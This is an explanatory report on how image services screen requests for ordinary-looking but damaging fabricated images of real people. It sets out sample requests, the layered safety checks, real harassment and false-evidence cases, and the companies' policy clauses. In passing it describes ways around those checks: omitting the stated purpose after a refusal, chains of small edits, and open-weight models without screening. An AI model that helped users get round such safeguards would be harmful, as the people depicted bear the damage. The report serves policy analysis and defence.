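# How Image Models Should Handle Mundane but Damaging Fabrications of Real People

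## What a mundane fabrication is and how an image service decides

A mundane fabrication is a synthetic or edited image of an identifiable person whose content is ordinary and which does harm only through what others take it to show. For example, a fabricated picture might show two people on a sofa with a baby whom one of them has never met. If somebody sends it to that person's husband as proof of an affair, it can end the marriage, but a filter for nudity or violence would not catch it. An identifiable person is a real person whom viewers can recognise from a face, a name, an account, a voice or the surroundings, so a screenshot of a chat with someone's name at the top also counts as an image of an identifiable person.

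Image services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini make pictures from written requests, often combined with photos the user uploads. There are three main views on how these services should handle requests for mundane fabrications of real people. The first is that the model should judge how the picture is likely to be used and refuse if that use looks harmful. The second is that the service should show real people only with their consent, whatever the purpose. The third is that the service should make the picture, label it as AI-generated, and leave platforms, employers and courts to deal with anyone who uses it to deceive people.

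### Five sample requests

| Short name | What the user asks for | A harmless use | A damaging use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The confession chat | A screenshot of a chat in which a named colleague admits to theft | A handout for a staff course on reporting theft, made with the colleague's agreement | An attachment to an anonymous email to the colleague's manager |
| The drunk friend | A friend's photo, edited so that the friend looks drunk | A birthday card for someone who famously never drinks | A message to the friend's employer, or to an ex-partner in a custody dispute |
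| The smiling mourner | A funeral photo with one mourner's expression changed to a smile | A family album, at the mourner's own request | A post claiming that the widow was glad to see him go |
| The partner and baby | An acquaintance shown as the user's partner, with a baby | A prop for a comedy sketch that the two are making together | A message to the acquaintance's actual partner |
| The politician's post | A social media post that a politician never wrote | A slide in a school lesson on spotting fakes | A share in local groups the night before an election |

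Each row describes one file. The chat on the course handout and the chat in the manager's inbox can be identical, pixel for pixel. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of how synthetic images come to serve as evidence, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to the role that someone claims for the picture. A generated invoice can be presented as a template or as a payment record, and people move money only in response to the payment record. Wu and colleagues mostly have institutions in mind, such as banks, hospitals and courts, but a husband who gets a picture of his wife with a stranger's baby also makes a decision based on it. They add that even a flawed picture can be convincing enough if the recipient trusts whoever sent it.

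The harmless column also contains some falsehood. A grandchild who looks through that family album in thirty years will think the smile was real. Most people would let this go, presumably because nobody loses anything by it, but that is already a judgement about consequences rather than the image.

Some related requests raise different problems. A sexual image of a real person wrongs that person even if every viewer knows it is fake. A forged passport or driving licence imitates a type of official document that a filter can recognise, and there are few innocent reasons to want a convincing one. A picture of a fictional person may mislead people, but it does not depict a real person who could lose a job because of it.

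### Public figures and private persons

Four of the five requests concern private persons, who have no public role. The fifth, the politician's post, concerns a public figure. An image model can often draw a public figure from the name alone, because its training data contained many captioned photos of that person. It is unlikely to be able to do this for a private person, so the user usually uploads a photo.

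A service therefore has much less information when the person is private. Software that reads requests can recognise a president's name, but it can't tell whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a colleague in the accounts department or a character in a training exercise. The uploaded photo helps only a little, because it could show the user, a sister who is in on the joke, or someone whose profile page the user copied it from.

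The two groups also differ in what happens once a fake gets out. Fact-checkers dealt with the invented photos of Donald Trump's arrest and of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket, both of which Wu and colleagues cite, but nobody fact-checks a picture sent only to someone's line manager. Public figures do have to put up with more, because satire and political comment need pictures of them. Some people fall between the two groups, such as a head teacher who is known to everyone in one town but whom no image model can recognise.

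### What image models could do by late 2026

Forging chats and retouching faces are older than AI, as are staging, darkroom work, digital editing and false captions. AI models reduced the skill and time required. By late 2026, a user could get any of the five pictures by describing it in a sentence or two, if the service agreed to make it.

The main hosted models at that point were OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5, released on 8 September 2026, Google's Nano Banana family, xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro. Alibaba also offers Qwen-Image 2.1, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside Alibaba's checks. Later, on 16 November, Google began switching Google Pics, its tool for making and editing images, to Nano Banana 2.1 (Gangwar, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, Android Authority, 2026).

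The confession chat and the politician's post both need legible text. Image models used to garble text, and their progress is recent and still uneven. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), which describes the model better known as Nano Banana 2, listed small text, long paragraphs and full pages among the model's weak points. A chat avoids the worst of these problems because it consists mostly of short lines in large type, although its timestamps are small. Google says Nano Banana 2.1 produces cleaner text, both in new pictures and in edits to existing ones. ChatGPT Images 2.5 lets a user replace the words in an image and leave everything else unchanged, which is enough to falsify a screenshot of a real conversation.

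The fake photos of the drunk friend and the smiling mourner work only if the face is still recognizable. Earlier models tended to return a face that merely resembled the person in the photo. According to Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT Images 2.5 can generate and edit your AI slop poster*, OpenAI's new model preserves faces from reference photos, keeps distinctive features in new settings, and can change one element without altering the others. Google likewise promises fewer unrequested changes, which may matter as much to a forger as the face does. An edit that gives a friend heavy eyelids is more convincing if the wallpaper behind her matches what everyone at the party remembers. Users can also edit in rounds, fixing one flaw at a time. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that safety tests should follow whole chains of edits, since a filter may respond differently to a series of small revisions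 than to one large request.

Models that accept several reference photos at once make it easy to create the partner-and-baby picture. Nano Banana Pro, the higher-end model in Google's family, accepts up to fourteen and can keep five people consistent across images. Qwen-Image 2.1 accepts ten, and Alibaba's hosted model accepts up to three. With a few pictures from an acquaintance's public profile, a user can ask for scenes in a maternity ward, at a christening and on a seaside holiday, all with the same two faces. These pictures don't corroborate one another, because they all come from the same uploads, but a recipient might well think they do.

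Image generation is also fast and cheap. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says the company generates more than 3 billion images a week, or about 5,000 a second, and that the new version cuts the wait for each image by up to half compared with the previous one. Google sells a cheaper model, Nano Banana 2 Lite, for bulk work, and an open-weight model costs its user only hardware and electricity. Someone who wants a convincing fake can afford to throw away twenty bad ones. Wu and colleagues caution that price lists show who could do this but not how many people do. Their comparison of models also relies on what developers publish about their own products, so it is a guide to features, not a ranking.

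### The order of the checks

At 5,000 images a second, no human can look at each request, so software decides. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company's report on the model's risks and protections, acknowledges that the model's added realism could make deepfakes more convincing without safeguards. It then describes the safeguards for the request, the uploaded image, the generator and the finished image, in that order.

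The service checks the request first. Before anything reaches the image model, a language model compares what the user typed with the company's policies, and the service refuses the request if it finds a violation. Because this check uses the user's own words, it is the best placed to detect a purpose, if the user mentions one. A request like "Make a chat where Daniel admits he took the money, I need it for HR" reveals very little about its purpose without the last clause, and anyone who has been refused once will leave that clause out.

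The service next checks the upload. OpenAI uses a separate monitoring model to examine the text and any images that go into the generator, including how they combine. This is the important step for edits, because a photo of a woman at a party and the words "make her eyes half closed and her cheeks red" are each unremarkable alone. Only together do they show that somebody wants a real person to look drunk. The service still can't tell from the combination whether she agreed, who took the photo, or whether she is the one typing.

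Training partly determines what the generator itself will draw. Google DeepMind lists filtering training data and further training on human feedback among its safeguards, and OpenAI filters its data to reduce personal information. These measures can make a model worse at producing sexual images or less likely to recognize a private person's name. They do little to stop a model from fulfilling the five requests, because the abilities it uses to draw a smile or set type for a poster also let it put a smile on a mourner or produce a fake chat.

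The last check examines the finished image before the user sees it. It is useful when a harmless-sounding request has produced a forbidden picture, for example when someone has described nudity without using the word "naked". It usually finds nothing wrong with a mundane fabrication, because a fake picture of a couple with a baby looks like the ones the service makes all day, many of them for real couples with babies.

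It is hard to tell from what the companies publish how well this sequence works on mundane fabrications. OpenAI ran a set of prompts, all written to produce forbidden images, through the complete system. With the first of the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, 21.9% led to an unsafe one that the checks blocked, and 1.09% led to an unsafe one that a user would have received. Those are good figures for a test designed to be difficult, but they don't show fabricated depictions of real people separately. OpenAI groups those in a category called "other", along with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to trick the system, where the share that got through was 1.64%. Even with separate figures, it is not obvious how a grader should mark a well-made picture of an acquaintance with a baby, since such a picture can be perfectly safe. Google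 DeepMind's list of the content that its safety policies aim to prevent doesn't help much either. It includes child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit material and bad medical advice, and its example of harassment is encouraging violence. A strict reader might count the confession chat as harassment, but the smiling mourner doesn't fit any of these categories.

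All of these checks end when the user receives the file, so they don't cover who receives the picture next or what caption goes with it. Suppose the user asks for the sofa picture, says it is for a sketch, and gets it. Ten minutes later the user opens a different app, finds the acquaintance's husband, and sends him the picture with the message "I thought you should know". The picture becomes harmful through these later steps, in which the image service has no part. The user may have been truthful about the sketch and thought of the husband only afterwards. OpenAI also monitors activity after the fact, but a ChatGPT conversation doesn't include what the user later told the husband.

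A service can still attach information to the picture about how it was made. Content Credentials, often called C2PA after the underlying standard, are signed metadata in the file that record its origin and edits. An invisible watermark, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, is a signal hidden in the pixels that a matching detector can read. A visible label is a notice to viewers that an image was made or altered with AI. ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses Content Credentials and SynthID.

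Open-weight models fall outside this arrangement. When someone runs Qwen-Image 2.1 on a home computer, no company screens the request or the picture, and the only checks are those the user leaves switched on. The licence and the law still apply, but neither involves a check before the image is made.

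## Recorded cases and what did the damage

What we know about these pictures after they leave the image service comes mostly from a handful of cases, many reported by local news. These cases are less clear-cut than the five sample requests. In some, nobody has established that an image model was involved, and in the most famous one, the supposed fake was real.

### A text message in Florida

In November 2024 Melissa Sims, a nurse in Naples, Florida, called the police on her boyfriend. He told deputies that she had punched, scratched and kicked him, but she says he slapped and scratched himself. The deputies arrested her for battery, and a judge ordered her to stay away from him and not speak to him as a condition of her bond.

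Weeks later by one account, and several months later by another, he reported that she had broken the order by texting him. *No one verified the evidence* (Pradelli and Mettendorf, 2026), a report for the Philadelphia station WPVI, says the message called him names and made disparaging comments. Officers arrested Sims when she came to court for a hearing in the battery case, according to the Orlando station WFTV. WFTV reports that she spent 24 hours in jail, though she told WPVI it was two days. She faced up to a year.

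The police had only a picture of the message. LaGrone interviewed Sims, without naming her, for *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail*. Sims said that nobody could produce the metadata or the original text: "Everything was a screenshot." The message was mild; people text insults to their former partners every day, and no filter would block a picture of one. The insult became grounds for an arrest only because of the court order, which an image model would have had no information about.

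It took eight months to undo. WFTV reports that phone company records proved Sims right about the messages. Sims also says a judge doubted that anyone would knowingly send a text that could get her arrested, but that alone is weak evidence because people do break no-contact orders. The phone records look stronger. Prosecutors dropped the bond charge. Sims turned down a plea deal on the battery charge, and a jury acquitted her in December 2025.

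Neither outcome was a finding that her former partner forged anything, and he told LaGrone's station that he did not create the text. AI's role is even less certain. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms linked to AI, describes the fabrication as alleged and the system as unknown in *Incident 1379*. Someone could have made such a screenshot without AI by saving a second phone's number under her name and texting himself from that phone.

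Detection software would probably not have settled the matter either. Pradelli and Mettendorf asked Rob D'Ovidio, who teaches AI forensics at Drexel University, to demonstrate the problem. He generated a photo with AI and ran it through three well-known detection programs, which gave probabilities from 1% to 62% that it was synthetic. This was his own photo, not the screenshot in the Sims case, and one photo can't establish how accurate the programs are in general. But the results suggest that a deputy could have learned little from a detector.

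### A family in Singapore

A real case closely resembles the partner-and-baby request. In *S’pore man targeted by former schoolmate who posted AI images of them*, Diviyadhaarshini (2026) describes an administrative assistant she calls Luke, who is single and has no children. Around December 2025, he learned that a woman on Instagram was presenting herself as his fiancée and the mother of his baby.

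The woman had invented a past relationship with Luke. Her pictures showed the two of them in their schooldays and on dates, her looking pregnant, and Luke with a newborn under the caption "My boys". Others used real children, his sister's son and daughter, then aged six months and one year. It took Luke several weeks to work out who she was. They had been at school together, but he had last seen her about 15 years earlier and says they had never exchanged more than two sentences.

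The pictures reached whoever followed the account. A friend of Luke's sister saw them and knew at once that the story was false, because Luke had neither a partner nor a child. The original photos confirmed this. In one, Luke sits behind a cake in a black shirt. In the edited version, he wears a blue shirt and holds a child, and the pattern on the chair is warped in a way typical of AI editing. This is much better evidence of AI than anything in the Sims case, although nobody has named the tool.

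Luke's sister asked the woman to take the pictures down and got no answer. In June 2026 she described the affair on Threads, where the post drew more than 12,000 likes, and the woman replied. According to the sister, the woman said she had done it out of love for Luke, and that living in a fairy tale and getting attention made her happy. Other people then came forward to say that the woman had posed as Luke online and befriended them with his photos. Some of those accounts dated from 2017, years before chatbots could generate family portraits. She later used AI to add a pregnancy and a baby to the deception.

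Luke has had trouble sleeping and concentrating at work, though no one has reported that he lost a job or a relationship over this. He and his sister have made their accounts private, and she says she has become anxious about posting anything. He went to the police, but lawyers advised him to seek a protection order under Singapore's harassment law instead. Kevin Liew, a lawyer whom Diviyadhaarshini quotes on that procedure, explained that an applicant need not always prove an intent to harass, because conduct likely to cause harassment, alarm or distress is enough. This matters because, if the woman's explanation is true, she may have wished Luke no harm and could have given a sincere and affectionate answer to a service that asked what the pictures were for.

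### Paparazzi photos with one thing changed

Tabloids have long invented celebrity pregnancies and affairs. *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Harrison Dupré, November 2026) describes accounts on X that now supply the photographs too, by changing one or two things in real paparazzi pictures. The singer Billie Eilish was carrying a water bottle, and the edit gave her a cigarette and a much thinner body. Edits made the model Kendall Jenner look pregnant and gave her a bottle of liquor. One account posted pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus looking unwell and blamed a divorce. A week later it put Cyrus's face on an old photo of the actress Lena Dunham and asked how Cyrus's body had changed so fast.

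Because most of each picture is genuine, the light, the street and the crowd look right. The newest models do small, local edits like these well. "Replace the bottle with a cigarette" is also among the most innocent requests an image service receives, and the claim about a breakup or an illness appears only in the caption, which is added afterwards.

The motive seems to be money. The accounts are mostly verified, so X may pay them when a post spreads, and many comment on each other's posts, perhaps to spread them further. Harrison Dupré exposed the edits by finding the originals. One post shows Cyrus kissing a "mystery woman" in Miami, but in the original Cyrus is kissing her fiancé, and the editor had left the woman in his clothes. No image model has been named, though the edits are clear when the two versions are compared.

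That comparison is mostly available to famous people, because agencies and newspapers keep dated copies of the original photos and anyone can search for them. Luke had the photo with the cake because it was his own. Sims had nothing to compare the screenshot with, because she says there was no original.

### A school in Wisconsin

Cynthia Rehberg is an associate principal at an elementary school in Elkhorn, Wisconsin. On 12 September 2025, two days after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed, another activist, Ryan Fournier, told his million Facebook followers that she had celebrated the death. He had a screenshot of a post. CBS 58's *Elkhorn administrator falsely linked to viral post about Charlie Kirk’s death* reported that the post was real but came from somebody else's account, under the name Cynthia Irene. The district superintendent, Jason Tadlock, said somebody had taken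 Rehberg's work photo from the school's page and attached it to the post.

Callers demanded that the district fire her, and some threatened to come to her home. NBC News' *Teachers' punishment for social media posts on Charlie Kirk's death* reports more than 900 voicemails and 1,000 emails within four days, some with death threats. The district's technology staff and an outside investigator went through her accounts and found no connection to the post. Fournier deleted his accusation and acknowledged that he had named the wrong person.

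This picture did not require AI. Both halves were authentic, but combining them made the picture false, and anyone can do that in a minute on a phone. The case resembles the politician's post, except that the target was a private person. Rehberg would have suffered the same harm even if every image service had refused to make the picture, so rules for image models cannot be relied on to prevent this kind of harm.

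AI has been used in cases at other schools and workplaces. WGRD, a Michigan radio station, reports that students in the village of Kingston used AI software and another student's photo to make a threat against their high school. The threat appeared on Snapchat on 19 October 2025, and the district called in the police and the FBI before it established that the threat was not real. In Washington State, a trooper is suing over an AI-generated video that shows him in uniform kissing another trooper. According to KIRO 7, he attributes the video to colleagues in his complaint. The voice-over is a joke, so his colleagues presumably knew that the kiss never happened, and his complaint is about ridicule. The video therefore falls outside the definition of a mundane fabrication.

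### The cheerleading video that was real

In March 2021, prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, announced that a mother, Raffaela Spone, had faked photos and videos of girls on her daughter's cheerleading squad. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Bucks County woman created ‘deepfake’ videos to harass rivals* (2021) reported their theory that she had sent the material anonymously to the coaches to force the girls off the team. The central item was a video of one girl vaping, and she had faced discipline over it. News outlets around the world covered the story.

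The deepfake allegation lasted two months. At a hearing in May, the district attorney's office conceded that the police were "unable to confirm the video evidence was falsified", as PhillyVoice's *Prosecutor now says mom charged with harassing daughter's teammates did not make* (2021) reported. Prosecutors later dropped the more serious charges, which rested on the supposed deepfakes. By the trial in March 2022, it was clear that none of the images had been doctored, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Bucks cheerleading mom was found guilty of harassing her daughter’s rivals* (2022) reported. The girl really had been vaping. The jury convicted Spone of harassment for the anonymous messages, and she got three years' probation, according to Gizmodo.

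Spone did send the messages, and the jury found that criminal. But she had become famous as a forger, which she was not. *Believe it or not* (Kleeman, 2024) reports that she became an outcast and received death threats. Her daughter told Inside Edition that she had stopped working.

In this case, police and prosecutors acted on a claim that a real video was fake before checking it. The claim was plausible because parents had told the police that the girls denied the events in the pictures, and deepfakes were widely known by 2021. It would be more plausible today, when anyone can generate such a picture in seconds. A teacher in the United States says that IDEA Public Schools dismissed him in December 2025 on a false charge of using "deepfake AI". He says its own audit found that he had visited no image-generation sites. HRD's *Teacher says IDEA Public Schools fired him over 'deepfake AI' claim*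 reports his side of a lawsuit, and a court may yet disagree with it.

Judges worry about the same thing on a larger scale. William Matthewman, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, told LaGrone that fake recordings concern him, but that he worries more about jurors distrusting genuine ones. General distrust of screenshots would help someone in Sims's position, but it would seriously harm someone whose only proof of a threat is a real screenshot. D'Ovidio's three detectors wouldn't help that person, because their results differed so much that each side could pick the one it liked.

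### What the cases have in common

Except for the paparazzi edits, each case did damage because a claim reached someone who could act on it. In Florida, a few officers and a court had the power to jail Sims, and they only had to believe one text. Spone wrote to some coaches and three girls' mothers. Rehberg's case involved a million followers, but only the school district could dismiss her. The district investigated first, which is probably the main reason she was cleared within days rather than months. The paparazzi edits need a large audience because that is where the money comes from, and no single reader has much power over Miley Cyrus.

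The claims were also ordinary. Former partners do send angry texts, men who seem single do turn out to have fiancées, and teenagers do vape. Teachers had posted about Kirk's death, and NBC News was covering those posts when Rehberg's name came up. People need little proof to believe a lie about a common event, so a mediocre picture is enough. This fits the argument of Wu and colleagues that trust in the sender can make up for flaws in the image.

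The maker, or alleged maker, usually knew the target, for example as a former partner, schoolmate or classmate. The acquaintance was sometimes very slight, as Luke's was, but it still gave the maker photos, a sense of what would be believable, and often a way to reach the right recipient. An image service has almost no information about this relationship or what the maker gained from it.

People acted before checking. Officers made arrests, an activist posted, strangers phoned the school, and a district attorney called a press conference. When somebody did check, the answer nearly always came from outside the picture, from sources such as the phone company, the photo agency, the login records, or a friend who knew that Luke was single. The Miami Herald's *Teen girls frame teacher for sexual misconduct with fake messages* reports that phone records also cleared a teacher in Louisiana after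 two girls, aged 15 and 16, circulated screenshots of sexual messages he had supposedly sent. The only clue from an image itself was the warped chair in Singapore, and by then the friend had already seen through the story.

Nobody knows which image model, if any, made the picture in any of the five main cases. In another case, from St. Petersburg, Florida, a woman gave the police a photo of a man she said had attacked her. Gadget Review's *AI Image Lands Woman in Jail for Fake Sex Assault Claim* says that she reportedly made it with ChatGPT, and that investigators found it in a deleted folder, dated several days before the alleged attack. But the photo apparently didn't show any particular real person. In the cases with a real target, it is impossible to tell whether a hosted service checked the request and allowed it, or whether the maker used an open-weight model with no checks. Those cases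 therefore can't be counted as failures or successes of any company's policy.

### Why the cases can't show how often this happens

Cases like these show how the harm happens but not how often, partly because many cases are never reported. Each of these targets found out about the picture, had some way to disprove it, and either was willing to talk to a reporter or had a court case that reporters could follow. There is no news story when a husband receives the sofa picture, believes it and leaves without a word, or when a manager quietly decides not to renew an employee's contract.

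Counts of these cases can also be too high. Reporters and prosecutors have attributed things to AI that were not, or may not have been, made with it. Heavy coverage can also make one case look like many. The AI Incident Database links 21 reports to the Sims case, which involved one woman and one screenshot. Journalists have tested whether image models will produce fakes, but those tests don't measure how many people ask for them.

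Herbert Dixon, a senior judge in Washington, D.C., told Pradelli and Mettendorf that ordeals like Sims's are becoming more frequent, but he gave no figures. Tracey Diamond, an employment lawyer, said of workplaces in July 2026, "We're not seeing it a lot yet," though she expects it to become more likely as the tools improve. Her firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, published her remarks as *AI Deepfakes Are Testing HR’s Ability to Spot Fake Evidence* (2026). Dixon and Diamond could both be right, since such cases could be increasing but still rare.

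Official statistics are no better. A member of Singapore's parliament asked how many police reports in 2025 concerned fake obscene images of real people. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) answered in *Police procedures in cases involving the circulation of AI-generated obscene images* that the police do not track how many of their obscene-materials cases involve such images. Luke's pictures, which showed a cake and a baby, would not have been counted anyway because they were not obscene.

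## What the companies' usage policies say

Every large image service publishes rules that its users accept when they sign up. These rules rarely mention fake chats, altered faces or invented relationships by name, so whether one of the five sample requests breaks them usually depends on a general clause about deceit, harassment, privacy or likeness, which companies word differently.

### Rules for users and limits in the software

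A usage policy binds the user, whereas a limit built into the software works whatever the user has agreed to. Midjourney, best known for its image generator, tells users in its *Community Guidelines* that it blocks some inputs automatically and that an input may break the rules even if it gets through. The guidelines are undated, but ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, lists an update on 11 May 2026. Models also sometimes decline requests that no rule forbids. So a user can't tell whether a company permits fake chats just by trying to make one.

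xAI added a built-in limit in January 2026, after critics accused it of letting people use its chatbot Grok to victimise women and children. According to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the company said it had taken technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. Software can at least attempt this, because a bikini is visible in the picture.

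When Meta launched its model Muse Image in July 2026, it said that built-in protections were designed to prevent violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). A filter can look for blood or nudity, but defamation is harder to detect because a picture is defamatory only if it conveys something false that damages a person's reputation. The software can't determine, for example, whether a man shown on a sofa with a baby is the baby's father.

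Some built-in behaviour changes the picture instead of blocking it. Dreamina, an image service from ByteDance's CapCut, may rewrite a risky prompt or give the model extra guidance, according to Dreamina's *Guidelines*, so a user might get a tamer picture than the one requested. It also puts a visible watermark on downloads. (In the United States, a separate company called TikTok USDS Joint Venture runs the site, as Dreamina (2026) discloses in its privacy policy.)

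Companies penalize users only after they break a rule, if at all, and by then someone such as the subject's husband may already have seen the picture. Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders. Midjourney threatens anyone who misuses its Editor, the tool for altering existing images, with suspension or a ban without a refund.

The rules also bind only the people who accepted them. One clause in *通义用户服务协议* (2025), the March 2025 user agreement for Alibaba's AI app Tongyi, comes close to addressing the harm in the recorded cases. In it, Alibaba tells users not to rely on output about a person for decisions that could seriously affect that person, such as decisions about employment or legal matters. But the manager who opens an anonymous email with the confession chat attached has probably never seen that agreement.

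### Clauses about purpose

Google's main rule depends on the user's intent. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last changed in December 2024, bars impersonating anyone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", as well as frauds, scams and other deceptive actions. Somebody who makes the partner-and-baby picture for a comedy sketch isn't trying to deceive anyone, so these clauses don't apply.

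They don't require a wish to hurt the person in the picture, either. The woman in Singapore who posted pictures of herself with Luke said she did it out of love, but she presented the relationship to her followers as real, which would probably count as a deceptive action. A ban on harassment alone would fit her case less well, at least if harassment requires hostility.

The uses prohibited by OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, include deceit, fraud, impersonation, harassment, defamation and election interference. The policies give each a few words and no definition, which leaves their scope unclear. For example, editing a photo of a friend to make her look drunk may not count as impersonation, since nobody is posing as her. Deceit is a better fit if the user passes the picture off as real.

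Midjourney's policy comes closest to describing a mundane fabrication. It forbids users to intentionally mislead the recipients of a generated image about its nature or source. This rule applies when the user sends the picture, which is when most of the harm in the recorded cases began. Adobe (2026) likewise forbids users to disseminate deceptive content that could lead to real-world harm. A user who makes the drunk-friend picture and leaves it on a laptop has not yet broken Adobe's rule.

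Google's policy covers both generating and distributing content, so a user who really wanted the picture for a sketch breaks it only if they then send the picture to the acquaintance's husband.

The exceptions also depend on purpose. Google may waive its rules for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. Dreamina also mentions satire and fictional settings in its content rules. The school lesson on spotting fakes would have a good claim to an exception.

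### Clauses about consent and confusion

OpenAI bars using someone's likeness, such as a photorealistic image or voice, without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Both conditions must be met, so the clause allows a realistic photo of a friend looking drunk if the friend has agreed, and an obvious cartoon of the friend even without agreement. The same words appear in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from October 2025, and the company's summary of the latest changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), doesn't mention likeness.

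The word "could" makes this clause stricter than Google's ban on impersonation. Suppose the birthday card is a surprise, so the friend hasn't consented, and the photo looks real. Everyone at the party will get the joke, but the picture could still confuse someone who found it later, so the user has arguably broken the rule. Google's clause would not apply, because the user isn't trying to deceive anybody.

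The consent condition has the opposite weakness, because it protects the people in a picture but not the person who has to decide whether to believe it. Two friends, for example, could both consent to a fabricated holiday photo meant to convince an immigration officer that they are a couple. The likeness clause would not prohibit that photo, so OpenAI would have to rely on its bans on deceit and fraud.

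Midjourney prohibits users from creating imagery of anyone, famous or not, "that could be used to harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm". Taken literally, this would rule out most realistic images of real people, since even an image of someone at a bus stop could harm them if they had told their employer they were ill in bed. Midjourney presumably intends a narrower rule, but it doesn't specify in its guidelines how likely the harm has to be.

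Other companies deal with consent in scattered places. Google's policy requires consent for personal data only where the law does. A Google help page about enforcement has almost the same name as the policy, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, and lists "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of misuse, without mentioning the law or deception. If Google applied that line strictly, a rule about deception would become one about permission, and a collage for a colleague's retirement would need the consent of everyone in it. The line is probably just a loose summary.

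An undated article from the radio station 92.9 NIN quotes a clause in Meta's AI terms that forbids uploading images of people the user knows to live in Illinois or Texas, unless a legally authorised representative consents on the person's behalf. The clause may no longer apply. It presumably exists because both states have laws on biometric data such as face scans. As worded, it forbids uploading a photo of a friend in Texas even with the friend's own permission, but doesn't require permission from a friend in Ohio. Meta's general terms, as ConductAtlas records them, also forbid using its products to share anything unlawful or misleading.

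Meta was far from a general consent rule when it launched Muse Image on 7 July 2026. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture unless the account holder had opted out. The person was not told. The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) reported that Meta withdrew the feature within days. Meta conceded that it had "missed the mark" in a statement reproduced in AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026), but the statement concerned only the tagging. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the model can also blend several photos, and a user can save those from a public profile by hand.

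### Clauses about the kind of content

Rules about content are the easiest to build into software because the software can check compliance at least partly from the image itself. Dreamina does not allow images of political figures, regardless of who asks or why. This protects politicians from fabricated photos, but it also blocks ordinary satire and does nothing to protect private people such as a colleague or a widow.

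Tongyi's agreement has some broader categories. It forbids insults, defamation and violations of privacy, and separately forbids hyping love affairs, scandals and misdeeds. The ban on hype doesn't require the story to be false, so it could apply to the edited paparazzi photos of Miley Cyrus even if she really had been getting divorced.

The company that runs Grok, which now publishes its rules as SpaceXSI (short for SpaceX Super Intelligence), has the most detailed list. Its acceptable use policy, effective 14 August 2026, bars deceptively impersonating a real person, depicting a person in a defamatory manner and "portraying them in a false light" (SpaceXSI, 2026). False light is a term from American privacy law for publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression of somebody. It fits the smiling mourner better than defamation does, because it is hard to say exactly what false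 fact a smile conveys.

SpaceXSI also bars fabricating or forging documents, records, evidence "or other information". The ban appears under a heading about causing harm or engaging in abuse, so it probably allows harmless props such as a novelist's invented letter, even though its wording alone would cover them. On that reading, the rule depends on the user's purpose as well as the content.

### OpenAI's 2025 rule on editing photos

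For a time OpenAI had a much simpler rule. In *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (22 July 2025), it told users not to edit images of any real person "without their explicit consent", whether or not the result could confuse anyone. Users would have needed consent to create the images of the drunk friend and the smiling mourner, and consent from every guest in the frame to brighten a wedding photo.

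It is unclear whether this rule still stands. The known copy is on a mirror site and dates from August 2025. OpenAI wrote the guidance for ChatGPT and its video app Sora, which closed on 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). The current usage policies don't repeat the ban on editing. OpenAI had also presented the guidance as tips for complying with its usage policies, so the ban may only ever have been a strict summary of them. Unless OpenAI confirms the ban, the likeness clause is the better guide to what users may do now.

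### The five requests under three policies

The table applies three of the policies to the sample requests. The entries for SpaceXSI cover only Grok's own app and website. X's terms apply to people who use Grok inside X, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026).

| Request | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI | What the model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The confession chat | Breaks the bans on deceit and defamation if the user passes it off as real; the likeness clause probably doesn't apply | Breaks the ban on impersonation if the user wants someone to believe it | Breaks the ban on fabricated records and evidence if it does harm; the handout is probably fine | Whether the colleague agreed, and who will receive the chat |
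| The drunk friend | Breaks the likeness clause if the friend hasn't agreed and the photo looks real | Breaks the ban on deceptive actions if it goes to an employer as real; the card is fine unless it counts as an insult | Breaks the false-light clause if viewers take it seriously | Whether the friend agreed, and whether the viewers will know it is a joke |
| The smiling mourner | Fine for the album if the mourner asked for it; otherwise breaks the likeness clause | Breaks the ban on deceptive actions if the user posts it as proof of her feelings | Breaks the false-light clause if the user posts it as real | Whether the user is the mourner or has her permission |
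| The partner and baby | Fine for the sketch if the acquaintance agreed; otherwise breaks the likeness clause | Breaks the ban on deceptive actions if the user sends it to the acquaintance's partner as real | Breaks the false-light clause if the user presents the relationship as real | Whether the acquaintance knows about the picture, and whether there is a sketch |
| The politician's post | Breaks the bans on impersonation and election interference if the user spreads it as real | Breaks the ban on impersonation if the user wants voters to believe it; a lesson might qualify for an exception | Breaks the ban on deceptive impersonation if the user spreads it as real | Whether the post will go to a classroom or to voters |

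Each answer depends on a fact that the picture almost never shows. OpenAI's likeness clause depends on whether the image looks real and whether the person agreed, and only the first is visible in the image. Google's rules depend on what the user intends, and SpaceXSI's often depend on what viewers will believe. The user can state any of the missing facts in a sentence, truthfully or not.

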